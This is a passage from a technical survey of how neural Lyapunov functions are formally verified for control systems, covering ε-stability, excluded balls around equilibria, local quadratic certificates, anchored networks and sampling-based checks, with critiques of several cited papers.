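A different response is to weaken the definition of stability until solvers can prove it. The best-known version is ε-stability, which Tan and Platzer credit to a 2019 paper by Gao and others. Ordinary stability requires that, for every positive distance, however small, trajectories that start close enough to the origin stay within that distance of it. ε-stability requires this only for distances of at least some fixed ε > 0. A starting ball that works for ε also works for every larger distance, so the definition only requires some ball around the origin from which no trajectory ever gets as far as ε.

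An ε-Lyapunov function proves this with two nested balls. It is a differentiable function V for which there are a smaller radius ε′ < ε and positive numbers α, β and γ, with β < α, such that

1. V ≥ α at every state of D outside the ball of radius ε;
2. V ≤ β inside the ball of radius ε′;
3. ∇V·f ≤ −γ at every state of D outside the ball of radius ε′.

A trajectory that starts in the inner ball cannot leave the outer one. To do so, it would have to leave the inner ball with V at most β and reach the outer sphere with V at least α, even though V decreases all the way between them. This argument does not require V(0) = 0, and neither set of conditions implies the other. The standard V for the pendulum satisfies all three conditions on its box if ε is more than 1.618 times ε′, the ratio above which its smallest value outside the outer ball exceeds its largest value inside the inner one. With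 a ball of radius 0.01 excluded, the conditions therefore prove ε-stability for any ε above 0.0162, the reach of the ellipse computed earlier.

Every inequality in the definition has some slack, and this makes the conditions suitable for a δ-complete solver. Two theorems describe the fit:

- **Soundness.** If the solver confirms the conditions, V is an ε-Lyapunov function and the system is ε-stable.
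- **Relative completeness.** If V is an ε-Lyapunov function, there is a δ > 0 such that the solver must confirm it when run with that δ or any smaller one.

The strict conditions have the first property but not the second, because no δ is small enough at the equilibrium. "Relative" means that the theorem assumes a valid V and does not guarantee that one will be found. The extra constants add little work. Bounds on V and its rate of change give α, β and γ, so the user only has to search for ε′, which can be done by bisection.

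Tan and Platzer restate the definition in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about differential equations. Their general formula takes two sets, P and R:

for every η > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of P stays within η of R.

In ordinary stability, P and R are both the origin. In ε-stability, P is the origin and R is the ball of radius ε. If P and R are both the ball, the property is stability of the ball as a set, which is stronger than ε-stability. If the ball is closed, this stronger property implies that no trajectory starting in the ball ever leaves it, whereas ε-stability allows trajectories that start in the outer part of the ball to leave.

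They used this formula to prove ε-stability for a simplified jet-engine model,

x₁′ = −x₂ − 1.5x₁² − 0.5x₁³,  x₂′ = 3x₁ − x₂,

with ε = 10⁻¹⁰, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof relies on an ε-Lyapunov function and on values that they supplied by hand for quantities such as ε′. The origin of this model is in fact asymptotically stable, because the eigenvalues of its linearisation have real part −½. The theorem they proved is weaker than the truth because of the notion they chose to formalise.

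ε-stability does not require convergence. A frictionless pendulum is ε-stable at its hanging position, but it can swing forever. An ε-Lyapunov function does imply a form of convergence, because V falls at a rate of at least γ while a trajectory is outside the inner ball, so the trajectory must eventually return to that ball. The table shows what each property or proof guarantees in continuous time.

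| Property or proof | Where trajectories stay | What they approach |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | As near the origin as required, if they start near enough | Nothing in particular |
| ε-stability | Within ε of the origin, if they start near enough | Nothing in particular |
| ε-Lyapunov function, starting in a closed and bounded sublevel set | Within ε, once they have entered the inner ball | They return to the inner ball again and again |
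| Decrease between levels c₁ and c₂ | In {V ≤ c₁}, once they have entered it | They enter {V ≤ c₁} in finite time |
| Asymptotic stability | As near the origin as required, if they start near enough | The origin |

The systems with the hidden circle are ε-stable for ε = 10⁻⁶ but not for ε = 4 × 10⁻⁷, because every nonzero trajectory that starts inside the circle eventually gets farther than 4 × 10⁻⁷ from the origin.

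### Discrete time: jumping out of the ball

The continuous-time proof does not carry over to discrete-time systems, because their trajectories jump. A single step from the excluded ball, where nothing has been checked, may land beyond the checked shell.

Let V = x² on the interval [−1, 1], and leave |x| < 0.01 out of the check. Let the next state be F(x) = x/2 everywhere except between 0 and 0.01, where F rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.005, then drops to 0.005 at x = 0.01. F is continuous, F(0) = 0, and V falls by three quarters at every checked state. However, a trajectory that starts at 0.64 halves seven times to reach 0.005, and its next state is 2, outside the interval.

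The missing condition concerns where F sends states in the ball. Let b be the largest value of V(F(x)) over x in the ball. Suppose that b ≤ c₂ and that no step from {V ≤ c₂} leaves the region where V is defined. Suppose also that V falls by at least γ in one step from every state of {V ≤ c₂} outside the ball. If {V ≤ c₂} is closed and bounded, every trajectory that starts there reaches the ball in finitely many steps. From the next step on, V never exceeds b, because a step from inside the ball gives V ≤ b by definition and a step from outside it lowers V. Once a trajectory reaches the ball, it therefore stays in the union of the ball and {V ≤ b}, and this union can be much larger than the ball.

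Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, bound the jump with Lipschitz constants. They measure distance by the largest coordinate in absolute value, so their ball is a box of half-width ε. They call V and its controller ε-stable if V(0) = 0 and, outside the box, V is positive and falls by more than some fixed ζ > 0 at each step. This is a condition on V, so it is closer to the definition of an ε-Lyapunov function than to ε-stability in the earlier sense.

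Their theorem also assumes that steps from a sublevel set {V ≤ ρ} stay in the checked region, and that the controller's output at the origin is within aε of the correct equilibrium input, for some constant a. Trajectories from the sublevel set then reach the box in finitely many steps. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the controller, and set

K = max(L_V, 1) · L_f · max(1, L_π + a).

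One step from the box leads to a state within Kε of the origin, where V is at most Kε. If Kε < ρ and the box of half-width Kε fits inside the checked region, trajectories eventually remain in {V ≤ Kε} and return to the small box infinitely often. By the theorem, a small enough ε also brings trajectories as close to the origin as desired, provided the check succeeds with that smaller ε. A single successful check at ε = 0.1 therefore does not prove this.

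Wu and colleagues use ε = 0.1 in all four benchmarks and report no value of K for any of them. The linear controllers from which training starts give some idea of K's size. A companion theorem, which guarantees that steps stay in the checked region, requires the region's half-width to be at least L_f · max(1, L_π + 1) · ε. For the inverted pendulum, L_π is about 3.0 and L_f about 3.2, so the half-width must be at least about 1.3, and it is 12.

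For the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, the controller's gains add up to 48. L_f is at least 1, because the cart's next position includes its current one. The requirement is therefore at least 4.9, but the region's half-width is only 1.0. Training changes the controller, so this does not show that the final certificate fails, but a reader needs the constants to know whether the theorem applies.

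Lipschitz constants also overestimate the jump. In the linearised cart-pole with the starting controller, one step from the box of half-width 0.1 raises the cart's velocity to at most 0.34, well inside the checked region. Such a state may still lie outside the certified sublevel set. The certified region of attraction has an average size of 0.021, apparently a volume in four dimensions, and the excluded box has a volume of 0.0016. If the two had the same shape, the certified region would be less than twice as wide as the box. The paper describes the box as 0.01% of the checked region, which obscures the fact that it extends a tenth of the way to that region's edge in every coordinate.

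A verifier can avoid the Lipschitz constants by bounding V(F(x)) directly over the excluded ball and comparing the bound with c₂. At the equilibrium, V(F(0)) = 0 is far below c₂, so this check does not have the difficulty that forced the exclusion.

### Small violations away from the equilibrium

Sometimes a verifier fails on a few small patches elsewhere in the region, because it runs out of time or because V really does increase there. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, prove that such patches can be harmless if they are small enough. They consider a closed and bounded shell c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ and a decay rate a > 0. The bad set consists of the states in the shell where ∇V·f ≥ −aV. It includes every state at which V rises and also those where V falls too slowly. Their theorem has these conditions:

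- f is locally Lipschitz, and V has a locally Lipschitz gradient;
- f is nonzero throughout the shell;
- V never rises at a rate of ac₁ or more;
- each connected piece of the bad set has a volume below some threshold.

Trajectories that start slightly below the level c₂ then eventually stay at or below a level slightly above c₁. The offsets from c₂ and c₁ shrink to zero as the size of the pieces does.

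The proof relies on the rate of change of V not varying abruptly. If V is rising at some state, a whole ball of states around it must also be bad. A trajectory along which V rises is therefore surrounded by a tube of bad states, which must fit inside one connected piece of the bad set. Since the speed never drops below a positive minimum, the tube's volume grows with time, and a small piece can contain it only briefly. V loses more while the trajectory enters and leaves the piece than it gains in the middle. f must be nonzero because a trajectory at an equilibrium inside a bad piece would stay there forever, however small the piece.

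In their example, trajectories spiral towards the origin at a steady rate except in a disc of radius 0.01 centred at (0.8, 0), where ‖x‖² can increase. The disc has area 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ and the theorem allows an area of up to about 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, so a disc of radius 0.012 would exceed the threshold. With the shell 0.7 ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ 1, the theorem shows that trajectories reach a disc of radius 0.7044. They describe the threshold as conservative, and the system is in fact exponentially stable from every starting state.

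The theorem still leaves the excluded ball to be dealt with, because the shell it covers must omit the equilibrium, where f is zero. A second theorem in the paper reaches the equilibrium by applying the first to every shell c ≤ V ≤ 2c as c shrinks to zero, but the tolerated volume shrinks with the shell. An unchecked ball contains entire shells, whose volume always exceeds the tolerated volume. The requirement of a Lipschitz gradient also rules out a V made of ReLU units, whose gradient jumps from one polyhedron to the next.

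### When practical stability is enough

The case for accepting a small excluded ball is that real sensors cannot resolve the states inside it. An encoder that divides a turn into 4,096 steps measures a pendulum's angle to within about 0.0015 radians, so the controller cannot distinguish angles inside an excluded ball of radius 10⁻⁶. Rounding in the measurement may also keep the pendulum moving by a step or so. A proof of convergence to the exact equilibrium would therefore describe an idealised loop with exact measurements.

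This argument must hold for the whole final set {V ≤ c₁}, which can be larger than the ball, and for each coordinate in its own units. With an excluded radius of 0.01, the pendulum's final set extends to about 0.016. In angle, that is about ten encoder steps, so the sensor would easily detect a persistent oscillation of that size. In angular velocity, it is below the roughly 0.03 radians per second that the encoder can resolve from two readings 0.05 seconds apart. The half-width of 0.1 in Wu and colleagues' pendulum is nearly six degrees. An engineer may accept an error of that size, but the justification has to come from the task, because the sensor can resolve much smaller angles.

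Even a very small final set is not enough when errors accumulate. If a certificate covers a vehicle's velocity but not its position, and shows only that the velocity stays within 10⁻⁶ metres per second of zero, the vehicle may drift more than 30 metres in a year. An oscillation too small to affect accuracy can still wear out a gearbox by reversing it every few seconds.

Practical stability is also not enough when a later proof assumes convergence. A common argument for two connected systems is that the second settles because the output of the first tends to zero. This argument does not hold if the output is only known to stay small. The difference also affects how a result should be worded. The tiny cube left out of Hyperlyve's check is negligible for most machines, but because of it the check does not establish the asymptotic stability that Yarbrough and colleagues set out to prove.

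## Closing the gap around the equilibrium

To prove convergence to the equilibrium, a certificate needs a second argument that covers the excluded ball. The usual argument for a smooth closed loop relies on the system being almost linear close to the equilibrium. Every stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function, which one can compute by solving linear equations. It is harder to establish how far from the equilibrium this function remains valid, and to show that the neural certificate guarantees trajectories will get that close.

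### The quadratic local certificate

Let f be continuously differentiable with f(0) = 0. The recipe has five steps.

1. Compute A, the matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian) of f at the origin, and write f(x) = Ax + g(x). The remainder g shrinks faster than ‖x‖.
2. Check that every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part.
3. Choose a positive definite matrix Q, usually the identity, and solve the Lyapunov equation PA + AᵀP = −Q for the symmetric matrix P.
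4. The function V_P(x) = xᵀPx changes at the rate −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x). Bound the second term, which comes from the remainder.
5. Find the largest level c such that this rate is negative at every nonzero state with V_P(x) ≤ c, for instance by bisection.

The set {V_P ≤ c} is an ellipsoid, so it is closed and bounded. By Lyapunov's theorem, the origin is asymptotically stable and the whole ellipsoid lies in its region of attraction.

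Numerical software solves step 3 only approximately. The error does not matter if the user keeps the computed P, then defines Q as −(PA + AᵀP), and confirms in exact arithmetic that P and Q are positive definite. This also proves that the eigenvalues have negative real parts, so step 2 is only an early warning.

For the pendulum, A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and its eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 0.87i. With Q equal to the identity, P has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which gives the V used so far. The remainder contributes the term bounded earlier, which is at most (√5/6)‖x‖⁴ in magnitude, so

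∇V·f ≤ −‖x‖²(1 − 0.373‖x‖²).

V therefore decreases at every nonzero state within about 1.6 of the origin. The largest sublevel set inside that disc has c = 1.85 and contains a disc of radius 1.01. An excluded ball of radius 0.01 is a hundred times smaller, and the cube that Hyperlyve leaves out is about a million times smaller.

### A test that does not vanish at the origin

The pendulum's remainder is simple enough to bound by hand, but bounding the remainder for a closed loop with a neural controller requires a solver. With Q equal to the identity, the solver would have to show that 2xᵀPg(x) is less than ‖x‖², and this check produces the false alarm at the origin described earlier.

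Liu and colleagues removed the difficulty in 2023 with the mean value theorem. Since g(0) = 0, one can recover g(x) by integrating its Jacobian Dg along the straight line from the origin to x:

Pg(x) = (∫₀¹ P·Dg(tx) dt) x.

Hence 2xᵀPg(x) is at most ‖x‖² times the largest value of 2‖P·Dg‖ on that line. The factor ‖x‖² now appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the condition

2‖P·Dg(x)‖ < 1.

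An ellipsoid contains the line segment from its centre to each of its points, so checking this condition at every state in the ellipsoid is enough. At the origin the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so a solver with any ordinary δ can confirm the inequality without an excluded ball. Because Dg is continuous and zero at the origin, some positive c always satisfies the condition.

For the pendulum, the condition becomes √5(1 − cos x₁) < 1, which holds for |x₁| up to 0.98 and gives c = 1.21. This value of c is smaller than the one from the hand calculation because the test uses the largest value of Dg on the line, while the integral uses the average. For a cubic remainder, the largest value is three times the average.

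Avoiding norms recovers some of the loss. If the symmetric matrix P·Df(x) + Df(x)ᵀP is negative definite at every state in the ellipsoid, the same integral, applied to f itself, shows that V_P decreases throughout the ellipsoid. The pendulum satisfies this condition wherever cos x₁ > 0.382, which raises c to 1.74.

| How one bounds the pendulum's rate | Largest level c | Largest disc inside the sublevel set |
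|---|---|---|
| Norm test, 2‖P·Dg‖ < 1 | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Symmetric-matrix test | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| By hand | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| Exact limit for this V | 10.1 | 2.4 |

The loss matters little because the test only has to cover the states where a direct check fails. Once the test has certified a small ellipsoid, a solver can directly check the rate of change of V_P between that ellipsoid and a larger one. Liu and colleagues built this second step into LyZNet, and for the pendulum it could raise c to just below 10.1.

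The published examples behave similarly. For a Van der Pol oscillator running in reverse time, Liu and colleagues certified c = 0.29, close to the norm test's limit of 0.298. Occasionally the test succeeds everywhere. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* applies it to an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, where the remainder is sin x₁ − x₁, whose derivative never exceeds 2 in magnitude. The left side of the condition is therefore at most 0.975 at every state, and dReal confirmed global stability within a millisecond.

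Anyone who reimplements the LyZNet version should correct the half-width of the box that encloses the ellipsoid, which the paper uses to test high-dimensional systems faster. The paper gives the half-width as c/λ_min(P), where λ_min(P) is the smallest eigenvalue of P, but it should be √(c/λ_min(P)). For the Van der Pol ellipse, the paper's formula gives 0.42, but the ellipse extends to 0.59 in x₂, so checking that box would miss part of the ellipse.

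In discrete time, the eigenvalues of A must have magnitude below 1, and the Lyapunov equation becomes AᵀPA − P = −Q. The corresponding test is whether DF(x)ᵀP·DF(x) − P is negative definite at every state in the ellipsoid. If it is, each step from a nonzero state in the ellipsoid lowers V_P, so trajectories cannot leave the ellipsoid.

### Why negative eigenvalues alone are not enough

It is tempting to stop after step 2. The eigenvalues prove that the origin is asymptotically stable, and the neural certificate proves that trajectories reach the excluded ball. But these two facts do not imply that trajectories converge to the origin. Consider

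x′ = −x(x² − a²)(x² − 4a²)/(x⁴ + 4a⁴),  a = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The derivative at the origin is −1, the same as for x′ = −x. At every state with |x| ≥ 10⁻⁶, V = x² falls at a rate of at least 1.38V, so an exact check outside radius 10⁻⁶ passes as well. Yet a trajectory that starts at x = 1 converges to another equilibrium at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Only trajectories that start within 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the origin converge to it.

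*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) points out that the eigenvalue test does not show how far stability extends. The missing quantity is the level c from step 5. In this example, every valid local sublevel set lies within 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the origin, so none can cover the excluded ball.

### Joining the two certificates

Suppose a solver has shown that a neural function W decreases at a rate of at least some positive constant wherever c₁ ≤ W ≤ c₂, and that {W ≤ c₂} does not touch the boundary of the checked box. W then leaves trajectories in its final set, {W ≤ c₁}. The joining condition is that this set lies inside the local ellipsoid:

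W(x) ≤ c₁ implies V_P(x) ≤ c.

Every trajectory that starts in {W ≤ c₂} then reaches the ellipsoid in finite time, and V_P guarantees that it converges to the origin. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* states this as a proposition. W need not be zero at the origin or decrease near it, because the proof does not use W inside {W ≤ c₁}. The joining condition is also easy for a solver to check, because a violation requires both W ≤ c₁ and V_P > c, and states near the origin are far from satisfying the second inequality.

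Liu and colleagues used this method to extend the small Van der Pol ellipse to 96% of the true region of attraction in their best run. Verifying the neural function took nearly seven hours.

If the check of the neural function omitted only a ball of radius σ, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the ball lies in the ellipsoid. This holds exactly when λ_max(P)σ² ≤ c, where λ_max(P) is the largest eigenvalue of P. V decreases everywhere in its sublevel set outside the ball, so each trajectory in the set must reach the ball, and from then on it cannot leave the ellipsoid. With the norm test's ellipsoid, the pendulum satisfies the inequality for any σ up to 0.82.

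*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, from August 2026, uses a condition of this second kind for systems identified from measurements. dReal checks the region outside the ball, and a semidefinite program chooses P so as to make the local certificate large. The remainder bound uses second derivatives. If Hᵢ bounds the norm of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the i-th component of f, and Pᵢ is the i-th row of P, then

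2xᵀPg(x) ≤ K‖x‖³,  K = ‖P₁‖H₁ + … + ‖Pₙ‖Hₙ.

V_P therefore decreases within a distance λ_min(Q)/K of the equilibrium, and the method accepts σ if σ is less than √(λ_min(P)/λ_max(P)) times that distance. Otherwise it retrains the controller.

The argument is sound in outline, but the paper's version has two flaws. First, it computes each Hᵢ over the ball of radius σ but uses it out to the distance λ_min(Q)/K, which may be far larger. For the pendulum with σ = 0.01 and the P above, the second derivative is at most 0.01 in the ball, so the formula yields a local certificate of radius 89, on a disc that contains dozens of other equilibria. Second, the bound has to hold at least on the smallest ellipsoid that contains the excluded ball, since a trajectory could otherwise leave the ball and return at a higher value of V_P. For the pendulum this is the ellipse computed earlier, which extends to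 0.016, and the corrected condition holds easily there.

The second problem is that the method estimates Hᵢ as the largest value at densely sampled points, so it may miss a higher value between them. Interval arithmetic would give a true upper bound with little computation, because the ball is small.

### Neural functions that are valid up to the equilibrium

Other methods avoid the second function. If V is twice continuously differentiable and its gradient is zero at the origin, the rate R = ∇V·f and its first derivatives are also zero there, but its second derivatives generally are not. For the pendulum, the Hessian of R at the origin is −2 times the identity, and each entry changes by less than 0.03 within a distance of 0.1. A verifier can confirm that the Hessian is negative definite throughout the ball. Taylor's theorem then gives R(x) < 0 everywhere in the ball except the origin.

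Liu's March 2026 paper on error bounds applies a version of this test to the residual r(x) = ∇V·f + ω(x). V strictly decreases if r(x) ≤ εω(x) for some ε < 1. Suppose ω(x) ≥ α‖x‖² in a ball around the origin, and r and its gradient are zero at the origin. If the Hessian of r has norm at most 2εα throughout the ball, then |r(x)| ≤ εα‖x‖² ≤ εω(x) there.

The value and gradient of a trained network are rarely exactly zero at the origin, so Liu replaces V(x) with V(x) − ∇V(0)·x − V(0), a correction from earlier work with Maxwell Fitzsimmons. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks the Hessian in a ball of radius 0.1 around the origin and the residual itself on the rest of the square [−1, 1]². A smaller ball makes the residual check harder, and a larger one makes the Hessian check harder. For an inverted pendulum and a network of 400 hidden units, both checks succeeded with ε = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ in about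 two minutes. This ε is far smaller than necessary, since any value below 1 is enough to prove stability.

The theorem assumes that the origin is asymptotically stable, so the eigenvalue test is needed to establish this locally. V has been shown to decrease at every nonzero state, and it cannot decrease without bound on a closed and bounded sublevel set inside the checked region. Each trajectory that starts in this set must therefore come arbitrarily close to the origin, where local stability makes it converge. The earlier counterexample had an unchecked ball in which trajectories could stop, but this method leaves no such ball.

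Bechihi and Kapnopoulos build the local behaviour into V. Their function is

V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀP_θx,

where φ(x) = W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) is a network with one hidden layer. The squared term has a quadratic part of its own near the origin. They choose P_θ to cancel this part and to add αP₁, where P₁ solves the Lyapunov equation with Q equal to the identity. The rate of V is then −α‖x‖² plus terms of third order, whatever the weights are. P_θ stays positive definite if α exceeds ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖²/λ_min(P₁), so they set α to β times this value, with β > 1.

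They also derive a radius within which the third-order terms cannot win. On a ball of radius R, let ‖f(x)‖ ≤ C_f‖x‖ and ‖g(x)‖ ≤ C_g‖x‖². V strictly decreases within the smaller of R and

β / (2[λ_min(P₁)(2 + ‖W₁‖R)‖W₁‖C_f + λ_max(P₁)βC_g]).

The method assumes that f is twice continuously differentiable and that the eigenvalues of A have negative real parts. In both experiments, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos exclude a ball of radius 10⁻⁴ but do not report the radius the formula gives, so a reader cannot directly confirm that the method covers the ball. It very probably does for their Van der Pol oscillator, where the formula gives at least 10⁻⁴ unless ‖W₁‖ exceeds about 2,000. With 512 hidden units, a norm that large would require weights with a root mean square above 60.

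### When the linear terms do not decide

All the repairs so far require every eigenvalue of the linearisation to have a negative real part. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the origin is unstable, so there is no stability to certify. If the largest real part is zero, the linearisation doesn't determine whether the origin is stable. For example, x′ = −x³ and x′ = x³ both have the linearisation x′ = 0, but the origin is stable only for the first.

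The first system has the Lyapunov function V = x², whose derivative along trajectories is −2x⁴. This is harder for the solver than the linear case because the margin at distance 0.01 is only 2 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing the derivative by x⁴ leaves −2. If the system has an extra term, as in x′ = −x³ + x⁴, the quotient is −2 + 2x, which is still clearly negative near the origin.

Liu's anchored networks, from August 2026, generalise this calculation. They apply when f(x) = f_d(x) + (a remainder of at most L‖x‖^(d+s), with s > 0), where f_d is homogeneous of degree d ≥ 1, meaning that f_d(kx) = k^d f_d(x) for every k > 0. The origin must be asymptotically stable for the leading term alone, x′ = f_d(x). A theorem by Lionel Rosier then guarantees a homogeneous Lyapunov function V_p for that leading term. The anchored function is

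H(x) = V_p(x) e^(N(x) − N(0)),

where N is a smooth network. The exponential is 1 at the origin and positive everywhere, so H inherits the positivity of V_p. The network's contribution to the rate also has one more power of ‖x‖ than the contribution of V_p. H therefore decreases strictly near the origin for every choice of weights.

How near depends on the weights, and a certificate needs the actual radius. Liu obtains it from the quotient introduced earlier, the rate of H divided by H‖x‖^(d−1). Along any fixed direction towards the origin, it tends to the corresponding quotient for V_p and f_d, which depends only on the direction. A verifier can bound the latter by some −η < 0 on the unit sphere, which does not contain the origin. Within distance ρ of the origin the two quotients differ by at most

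M_q Lρ^s + ρL_N(M_d + Lρ^s),

where M_q and M_d bound the gradient of log V_p and the leading term on the unit sphere, and L_N bounds the gradient of N on the ball. If this sum is below η, H decreases at every nonzero state of the ball. A solver then covers the rest of the sublevel set and checks that the set stays clear of the boundary of the box. Since the same function serves throughout, there is nothing to join.

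One of Liu's examples has the leading term

x₁′ = 4x₁³ − x₁²x₂ − 6x₁x₂² − x₂³,  x₂′ = x₁³ + 4x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂² − 6x₂³.

The system has zero linearisation and no polynomial Lyapunov function. Its trajectories spiral into the origin, but they can first move out to 34 times their starting distance. One Lyapunov function for it is V_p(x) = ‖x‖² exp(−10x₁x₂/‖x‖²), with V_p(0) = 0, and a direct calculation shows that it decreases along trajectories at exactly the rate 2‖x‖²V_p. Liu learned a neural V_p of the same form, a power of the distance times the exponential of a function of direction. Liu then added terms of degree five and above that push trajectories outwards, and certified a region of attraction with α,β-CROWN in 53 seconds and with dReal in 346 seconds. For a ten-dimensional system, Liu tested only sampled points and calls the result numerical evidence.

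Anchored networks do not cover every stable equilibrium. The system

x₁′ = −x₂ − x₁‖x‖²,  x₂′ = x₁ − x₂‖x‖²

has eigenvalues ±i, and its origin is asymptotically stable because ‖x‖² falls at the rate 2‖x‖⁴. But its leading term is a pure rotation, whose trajectories circle the origin forever, so Liu's assumption fails. The same happens if one eigenvalue is zero and the others have negative real parts. Such cases need a separate analysis of the directions in which the linear terms neither attract nor repel.

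### ReLU controllers with a kink at the origin

A ReLU controller is piecewise affine, and if one of its kinks passes through the equilibrium, f has no Jacobian there. Automatic differentiation still returns a value, and PyTorch, for example, takes the derivative of max(x, 0) at zero to be 0. For the loop x′ = −x + u with u = 3 max(x, 0), it therefore gives a Jacobian of −1 at the origin, and the eigenvalue test passes. But the origin is unstable, because x′ = 2x for every positive x.

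In a network without biases, every first-layer kink passes through the origin. Biases usually shift the kinks away from it, and the five steps then work inside the polyhedron that contains the origin, though this polyhedron may be too small to cover the excluded ball.

The symmetric-matrix test still works when the dynamics have kinks, provided that all eigenvalues of PJ + JᵀP are below some fixed negative number for the Jacobian J on every piece that meets the ellipsoid. The integral argument holds because the line from the origin to x passes through finitely many pieces. In the example, J is −1 on one side and 2 on the other, and no positive P satisfies the condition for both. Checking the eigenvalues of each J separately is not enough, since in three dimensions two stable linear systems that agree along a plane can combine into an unstable one. The test can also fail on a stable loop,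 because there may be no single P that works for all its pieces.

In that case V has to be more flexible than a quadratic. Near such a kink the loop resembles a switched linear system, which changes between several linear laws. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Stability Certificates for Linear Switched Systems* (Debauche, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm, with a soundness guarantee, that learns ReLU certificates for discrete-time systems of this kind.

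### An equilibrium that is slightly displaced

If a controller's output is slightly wrong at the origin, or if the real system differs from the learned model, then f(0) is a small nonzero vector and no certificate can prove convergence to the origin. Yang and colleagues subtract the network's output at the goal state, which removes the controller error but not the model error.

The symmetric-matrix test can still prove convergence to the true equilibrium, even if nobody knows exactly where it is. Let E be the ellipsoid {V_P ≤ c}, and suppose that at every state of E the eigenvalues of P·Df(x) + Df(x)ᵀP are at most −m, for some m > 0. Integrating from the origin to x now gives

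∇V_P·f ≤ −m‖x‖² + 2‖Pb‖‖x‖.

V_P therefore decreases wherever ‖x‖ > 2‖Pb‖/m. If every point on the boundary of E is farther than this from the origin, no trajectory leaves E, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem E contains an equilibrium x*. Taking the same integral from x* to x shows that (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*) falls at a rate of at least m‖x − x*‖². So every trajectory that starts in E converges exponentially to x*, which lies within 2‖Pb‖/m of the origin.

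Suppose a constant torque error of 0.001 acts on the pendulum. On the ellipse V ≤ 0.31, where |x₁| stays below 0.5, m is 0.80, and the bound puts the equilibrium x* within 0.0028 of the origin. Its actual angle is 0.001. A neural certificate centred on the origin can still show that trajectories enter E, but its excluded ball must contain x*, because the rate of change of any V is zero at an equilibrium. The claim should then be asymptotic stability of x*.

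The same argument covers every machine whose equilibrium error and Jacobians lie within known bounds. A bound on the error in the velocities f(x) is not enough, however small. The second system with a hidden circle, described earlier, differs in velocity from an ordinary stable spiral by at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ at every state, but its origin is unstable.

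## Checking at sampled points: when it is a proof and when it is not

The solvers described so far check the decrease condition over whole boxes of states. Evaluating it at single states takes much less computation, and it is often the only option when the dynamics come from a simulator or measurements. What the user can conclude from the samples depends on what else they know.

| Use of samples | What else it needs | What follows if no sample fails |
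|---|---|---|
| Testing | Nothing | V decreases at the sampled states |
| Covering | A proven limit on how fast the rate of change of V varies between samples, and a large enough margin at each sample | V decreases at every state of the covered set |
| Statistical bound | Independent random samples, drawn after training | With high confidence, violations fill at most a small share of the region |

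### Testing

A sampled state where V increases is a real counterexample, so sampling is a good way to find faults. But if no sample shows an increase, V could still increase at states between the samples. In the second system with a hidden circle, described earlier, V increases only within 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the origin. The chance that any of a million random samples from the square [−1, 1]² lands in that disc is about one in five million.

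An optimiser that starts from sampled states and climbs towards higher rates of change will find more faults than sampling alone, but finding none does not prove that there are none. The first version of Hyperlyve, for networks with a single hidden layer, used this kind of search. *HyParLyVe* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "sound and complete verification". Its check that V is positive fits that description, because V is affine on each polyhedron and so takes its lowest value at a corner.

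For the decrease condition, the program has to find the largest value of ∇V·f on each polyhedron. It uses SHGO, an optimiser that samples the function, builds a mesh from the samples and starts local searches from the promising regions. Wayment and colleagues write that this "guarantees finding the global optimum", but that holds only if the samples are dense enough, and the program has no bound on f from which to calculate the required density. Yarbrough and colleagues later wrote that the first version "only provided asymptotic soundness under sufficiently dense sampling". A finished run therefore tests the decrease condition but does not prove it. SHGO probably did not miss a maximum in the published examples, because their dynamics are polynomials of degree two or three, which makes narrow peaks unlikely. The later version replaces SHGO with branch-and-bound.

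### Covering a region with samples

Let R(x) be the rate of change of V, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for it, so that |R(x) − R(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖. Suppose every state of the region lies within r of some sample, and R(xᵢ) < −Lr at every sample xᵢ. For any state x with nearest sample xᵢ,

R(x) ≤ R(xᵢ) + L‖x − xᵢ‖ < −Lr + Lr = 0.

V therefore decreases throughout the region. This is a deterministic proof, and it also works in discrete time with V(F(x)) − V(x) in place of R.

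The number of sample points needed depends on how close to the equilibrium the check has to go. At distance ρ from the origin, the pendulum's margin is about ρ². With L = 10, which is larger than the pendulum needs (3.3 would be enough), the covering radius r must be below ρ²/10. A square grid on [−1, 1]² with covering radius r has about 2/r² points, and the corresponding grid in n dimensions has about (√n/r)ⁿ.

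| Radius of the excluded ball | Covering radius | Samples in 2 dimensions | Samples in 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10³² |

Finitely many samples leave a neighbourhood of the equilibrium at the origin uncovered. Because R(0) = 0, the margin at a sample is at most L times its distance from the origin, so the ball that the sample covers stops short of the origin. Samples and a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics also cannot determine what happens inside that neighbourhood, since the second system with a hidden circle has an ordinary constant of at most 2.25.

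The sample counts in the table are high in large part because the check uses one radius and one constant everywhere. If each sample covers as large a ball as its own margin allows, the two-dimensional counts drop to roughly 16,000 and 1.6 million. The slope of R also shrinks near the equilibrium, to about 2‖x‖ for the pendulum. If the constant is adjusted to match, a sample at distance d from the origin covers a ball of radius 0.36d, and about 50 more samples bring the check ten times closer to the origin.

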